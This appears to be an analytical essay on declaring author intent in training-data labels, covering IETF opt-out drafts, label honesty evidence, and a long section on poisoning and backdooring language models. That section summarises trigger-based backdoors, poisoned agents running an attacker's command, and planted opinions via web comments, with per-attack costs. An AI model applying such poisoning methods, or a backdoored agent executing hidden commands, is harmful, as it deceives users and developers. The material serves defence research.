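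The group's latest vocabulary is a September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). It has three categories: training a generative model on a text, feeding the text to a model as input, and using it for search. A site can allow or disallow each one, for example with "train-ai=y, search=n", and any category it leaves out counts as unknown. The draft does not yet have the group's consensus, although the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard. According to minutes from an IETF meeting in March, the group had already removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary. Engineers who find it this hard to agree on what "AI use" means are unlikely to agree quickly on "persuade" or "satire".

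Adding "intent=satire" to such a statement today would have no effect, because the draft requires software to ignore labels it doesn't know. The group could define intent labels in a later standard, since new labels don't have to concern permission. But as Keller and Thomson point out, a reader can tell only that a statement in robots.txt came from the server. A newspaper that runs a site, for example, may not know whether a columnist was joking.

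On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a single opt-out from AI training. Kelley's draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, describes the method, in which a site adds only a few ordinary lines to robots.txt, using its existing grammar. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) expects it could still become the standard in practice because all four companies have committed to deploying it by 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour the signal and implement it in the coming months.

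Even this simple label won't mean quite the same thing everywhere. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply it to "grounding", in which the Gemini model consults web pages while answering. In March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an AI opt-out, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

An earlier proposal, *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025), had much the same three categories and expired in April 2026.

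Records of how honestly people use opt-out signals such as "Do not train on this" won't help predict how honestly they would declare intent. An opt-out is a request, so it can't be false in the way "this is satire" can. Someone without the right to speak for the author can make the request, but nobody has to check it against the text.

*Classification and Tagging System for Digital Content to Preserve Clean Datasets* (Williams, 2025), a draft, is the closest proposal to a declared label for training data. Each item would have a record of its author, date, licence and origin ("human", "ai" or "hybrid"). The IETF had not endorsed the draft, which was due to expire in December 2025. The draft tells developers to exclude "ai" and "hybrid" items wherever they need purely human text. This repeats the mistake in Internet Explorer's rule, because text written with AI can get into such a dataset only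 if its label is false.

Williams expects people to falsify the records and recommends digital signatures as a safeguard. A signature can prove who made a declaration and that nobody has altered it since, which would stop a third party from relabelling someone else's article, but it can't prove that the declaration was true. The closest thing to a working way to declare intent is therefore schema.org's pending type for satirical articles, which covers only one intent.

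### Whether writers would want to

Authors will label their work for AI companies only if they are willing to help those companies. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 33 writers who differed in genre, how they published and how they felt about AI. The writers had nuanced views of the technology and worried less about it than about the imbalance of power between themselves and the companies. They cared about respect for writers and their work, but many of their principles conflicted with what they realistically expected, including how little control they would have.

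A novelist who believes that a company will use her book whatever she says has little reason to spend time labelling it. A corpus of voluntary labels would therefore underrepresent the people who object most to AI training and overrepresent marketers, who want models to absorb their text. Developers could make labelling more attractive by attaching it to something authors already want, such as the opt-out or credit when a model uses their work, though people will also try to get credit dishonestly.

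### What makes labels more honest

None of these systems included an experiment in which some publishers faced checks and others did not, so the evidence about what works comes from rough comparisons.

Verification only works if someone actually checks the labels. In the P3P study, 391 of the sites with codes also held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, and 34% of those had errors in their codes, the same rate as the other sites. TRUSTe apparently wasn't reviewing the codes. Leon and colleagues expected that there would have been fewer errors if Internet Explorer had run the same simple checks they did, but they added that errors that programs can't easily detect might then have increased. The O'Reilly string supports this worry, since it would have passed all their checks.

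Penalties seem to work to some extent, and the best evidence is the gap between Apple's labels and the apps' privacy policies. The company behind an app is responsible for both, but it admits to far more in the policy, where an omission can get it into legal trouble, than in the label, where honesty mainly loses it customers. Part of the gap comes from the classifier's errors, but the direction is what one would expect from these incentives. The policies still aren't more accurate, because companies protect themselves by admitting to everything they might conceivably do. Authors who feared punishment for a false "inform" label might similarly label everything "opinion".

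Penalties do little to keep labels honest if nobody enforces them. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. By 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission had not taken action against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy, though it probably had the power to.

The third approach is to make sure that no particular answer earns a reward. Leon and colleagues looked at advertising companies that let people opt out of tracking with a special cookie. Because the cookie's purpose is harmless, the browser would presumably have accepted it with an honest code. Only one of the 11 companies that sent a code made an error. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the theory that people lie less when they gain less by it.

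Developers of language models have some control over this incentive. If they filter out everything labelled "persuade", advertisers face the same choice they faced with Internet Explorer. Conditional training keeps documents under every label, so nobody has to lie to get a text into the corpus. This doesn't remove the incentive to lie altogether, because advertisers would still prefer the label "inform".

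The error rates in these cases are hard to apply to intent labels. People should make fewer mistakes with intent labels than with P3P, because "joke" is easier to understand than a code such as IVDo. They should also lie less at first, because one label has a small and uncertain effect on a future model, whereas a P3P code immediately kept an advertiser's cookies from being blocked. But lies about intent are harder to catch than an app's hidden data collection, so misreporting could exceed the break-even rate without developers finding out.

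The P3P case also suggests that a few software companies may affect the accuracy of labels more than millions of individual authors do. Free web hosts such as Tripod, which alone produced 23% of the faulty P3P statements, seem to have sent the same codes for thousands of their users' sites. If a popular blogging program filled in "inform" by default, most of its users would leave it there, and a model developer would collect millions of labels that no author had chosen. A program that left the field blank until the author chose a label would produce fewer but more useful labels.

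## Attacks on training data and defences for declared labels

Suppose a company sells a useless food supplement and publishes thousands of articles praising it, all labelled "inform". A model trained on the articles without labels learns that some web pages praise the supplement, but one trained with the labels learns that informative pages praise it. The second model will then draw on those articles when users who want facts ask for informative text.

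This is an inference from how conditional training works. No one appears to have published an experiment that mixes false intent labels into a corpus and then tests what the model writes under the label. The closest evidence is an alias experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which false definitions with a usually reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions with an unreliable one.

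An attacker probably gains the most from false labels when few honest authors use labels. Suppose an attacker adds 100,000 documents labelled "inform" to a hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, half of them informative. The attacker supplies 0.02% of the documents with that label if every honest author of an informative text declares it, but 1% if only one in fifty does.

Some people already write to influence AI systems. In August 2026 the Guardian reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website in the form of an American think tank that had published 124 reports in nine days, apparently to influence what AI systems say about Israel and Palestine. According to AIthropology Lab's *Manufacturing the source to manufacture the answer* (2026), the institute acknowledges funding that traces to the Israeli government's advertising agency, but maintains that the funder doesn't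 choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions. The institute would presumably label its reports "inform" and defend the choice. Other groups only want to do damage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false stories to AI systems, and says such groups once got a search engine's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

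### Backdoors

Poisoning means planting text in training data to change what a model does. In many experiments, the planted text creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

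The label "inform" would appear on millions of honest documents, so the attacker's share of the documents with that label probably matters more than the number of false ones, and 250 false labels wouldn't necessarily corrupt it. A backdoor is in effect conditional training with a secret tag. No clean document contains the trigger, so extra clean text does little to teach the model what should normally follow it. A label like "inform" could be similarly vulnerable in rare combinations. If the supplement company wrote every document that both mentions its product and carries the label, there would be no honest examples to counteract the false ones, and a few hundred documents might be enough.

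Backdoors can also survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger was present. When the trigger was file paths containing a certain company's name, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, even the largest did so on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

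The most effective poison usually stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, instead of demonstrating it in sample conversations. O'Brien and colleagues similarly gave their quarantine token its meaning through documents about it. An attacker might therefore be able to corrupt a label by publishing text about what it means, without putting the label on any document. This would presumably be hard with a label that millions of authors already use consistently.

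### Planted opinions

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much planted text would reach a training corpus. They simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, taking the pages from a public web crawl and the filters from an openly documented corpus.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
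| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but not by detecting the attack, since they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments.

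The researchers trained models of five sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, on text with small amounts of planted opinion, such as claims that Boeing is better than Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The remaining difference could be noise, because the test had only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this training. Planted facts may take hold less gradually than opinions. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models training on false facts switched abruptly to the wrong answer. Under the heaviest poisoning, this happened after about 100,000 tokens.

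The planted opinions faded in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it has little chance to correct how the model responds to it. Post-training can still remove a backdoor in some cases. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off one planted a stage earlier. But if the missing trigger is the reason, false labels could do more lasting harm than unlabelled propaganda, because post-training data would rarely carry an "inform" tag either.

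None of these experiments trained models on intent labels or varied who supplied them. But declared labels would be vulnerable to the comment attack, because a comment under an honest article would inherit the article's label. The attacker would benefit from the label "inform" without declaring anything. Graf and colleagues suggest having extraction programs treat comments separately from a page's main text, which would also stop an author's label from covering other people's words.

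### What a false label costs

| Label | How an attacker gets a false one | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declared intent | Types a different word | Nothing |
| Inferred quality | Rewrites the text in a style the classifier likes | One machine rewrite per document |
| Web address | Buys an expired domain, or posts on someone else's site | $60 for 0.01% of a large image dataset in 2023 |

Fooling a classifier takes only a little more work than typing a false label. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model restructure 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. Three classifiers that developers use to select educational text gave the new versions higher average scores, and at the usual threshold each accepted roughly 5% to 7% of the pages only in their rewritten form. The rewriting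 wasn't aimed at any of the classifiers, so an attacker who tried several versions and kept the best would presumably do better. Format can matter as much as style. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports that one widely used classifier ranked every question from two well-known benchmarks among the top 5% of documents. These classifiers judge quality, though, and one that judged intent might be easier or harder to fool.

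A web address is harder to fake because someone has to control the site, but that control can pass to someone else. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that listed only web addresses and captions or names, so each developer had to download the images later. Anyone who bought an expired domain could replace its images while the dataset's labels stayed the same. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. They also showed that someone could vandalise Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the false text stayed in the snapshot after editors had removed it from the site.

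After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted a check that compares each download with a fingerprint of the original file. Declared labels need the same protection, or a label of "inform" that an author chose honestly could end up on text that someone has since replaced. Attackers would probably gain the most from hijacking respected web addresses, since *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read images as well as text treat some news outlets as more credible than others by default.

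### Defences and counter-moves

The easiest defence is to delete anything in a document's text that looks like one of the developer's tags. Otherwise a hoaxer could leave the label field blank and type "Author's intent: report" as the first line of the article. A simple search finds exact copies of a tag, so an attacker would write near-copies. Jia and Wu found that a model fine-tuned with "(Reward: 5)" beside the right answers also followed "(Quality: High)" to a wrong answer on 80% of questions, and a star rating on 91%. A tag that only the training program can insert, like the separate channel of Castillo and colleagues, solves this problem better. Neither defence helps when an author lies in the label field.

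A developer can catch some of those lies by comparing each declared label with one that a classifier infers from the text. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to image-text pairs, filtering out suspected poison according to how well different features of a pair agree. Its tests include attackers who know exactly how the filter works, and a check on intent labels would need such tests too. If attackers rewrite falsely labelled documents until the classifier agrees with the labels, the check can leave a higher proportion of false labels than no check would, as in the break-even example.

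Requiring verified identity stops people from using someone else's reputation without permission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to take part. The operation could not have used their names if each expert had needed to sign. But people can still lie under their own names, and an attacker can pay them to do so. The requirement would also exclude honest authors who need to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

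Developers could instead rate each source by the accuracy of its past labels. A new website would start with little influence, so a publisher caught lying would gain less by starting again under another name. An attacker could still build a good record over time. A publisher that labels 24,750 documents correctly and lies about 250 has a 99% accuracy record, and language models make the honest documents easy to produce. A faster method is to buy a domain that already has a good record. Developers could reset the record when a domain changes owner, and compare copies of a page from different dates, as Graf and colleagues suggest for spotting planted comments.

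Random audits would work quite well against the patient publisher if auditors could recognise false labels. If they check 1% of its documents, they have a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of picking at least one of the 250 with false labels. If they recognise only one false label in ten, their chance of catching the publisher falls to 22%. The publisher can also spread the 250 documents over 250 websites, so that each discovery exposes only one document.

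Audits are still worth doing because they measure how common misreporting is. If auditors check 1,000 random "inform" labels and find 50 false ones, the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%, or higher if they missed some. Testing the trained model can't replace an audit. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), a model that scores chatbot answers stayed accurate on an ordinary test even after researchers tampered with 10% of its training data.

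The remaining defence is to estimate how often each label is true, using a small set of documents whose real purpose the developer has established. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists small trusted datasets among the known defences against poisoning. From such a set, a developer might find that 90% of documents declared "inform" are informative and 10% are advertising. *RIVET* (2026), a study of voice editing, notes that developers of other generators have used estimates like these either to give the model the label's reliability as an extra input or to correct the label itself.

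Stating a label's reliability in words seems to be a weak defence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-choice questions with a note about which answer a predictor had chosen and how often the predictor was right. Both models moved substantially toward that answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance level, or 0%.

Models also misuse labels that describe how trustworthy a source is. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped "high" and "low" trust labels on evidence without changing the evidence itself. The models' confidence nearly always moved in the right direction, but the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts by Qwen3 models and up to 50% of those by an existing fact-checking model. In the main test, most of these changes were to or from "not enough information",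 which is arguably reasonable, but some went from "supports" to "refutes" or back. Telling the models that labels shouldn't decide the verdict made them change it more often, mostly by abstaining. Training on both versions of each claim, with the same correct answer, reduced the changes by 7% to 35% in four of six tests for a model with 4 billion parameters, but had no detectable effect on one with 8 billion.

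Reliability estimates learned from a trusted set hold only for documents like the ones in the set. If the set contains mostly news, an attacker can label news honestly and mislabel documents about health products. The estimates also go out of date as authors change their behaviour, so the developer has to keep collecting trusted examples.

### Honest authors who look dishonest

Checking declarations against a classifier is hardest on people whose honest labels are surprising. Suppose 1,000 documents declare "satire" and 900 of them are satire. If the classifier misses 30% of real satire, about the rate at which Oprea and Magdy's readers missed intended sarcasm, it flags 270 honest declarations. If it also flags 80 of the 100 false ones, 77% of the 350 flagged declarations are honest.

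The 270 are unlikely to be a random sample of satirists. They will include deadpan writers, people who write in a dialect or a second language, and anyone working in a genre that was rare in the classifier's training data. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning that filtering without careful attention to context is likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". A professional propagandist can avoid being filtered out by rewriting every text until the classifier's output matches the declared label.

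The classifier may also be wrong. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that a popular quality classifier strongly favoured some subjects, such as science. They also had people rate 100 pages using the instructions a language model had followed to label such a classifier's training data. The people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. The typical gap may be smaller, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed a lot after rewriting.

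Rejecting every disputed declaration would also discard what authors know. If a developer keeps only the declarations that match the classifier's labels, the remaining labels are those the classifier would have assigned anyway, though with fewer errors.

Disagreement between the two labels is more useful for choosing which documents to audit. Until someone has checked a disputed document, the developer can train on it without an intent label. An honest satirist's work then stays in the corpus but has less influence on how the model writes satire. The developer could also put both labels in the tag. The Romney story would then carry "Author's intent: satire" and "Classifier: misinformation, 0.7", and the model could learn from many such documents which label is usually right when they conflict. Nobody appears to have tested this.
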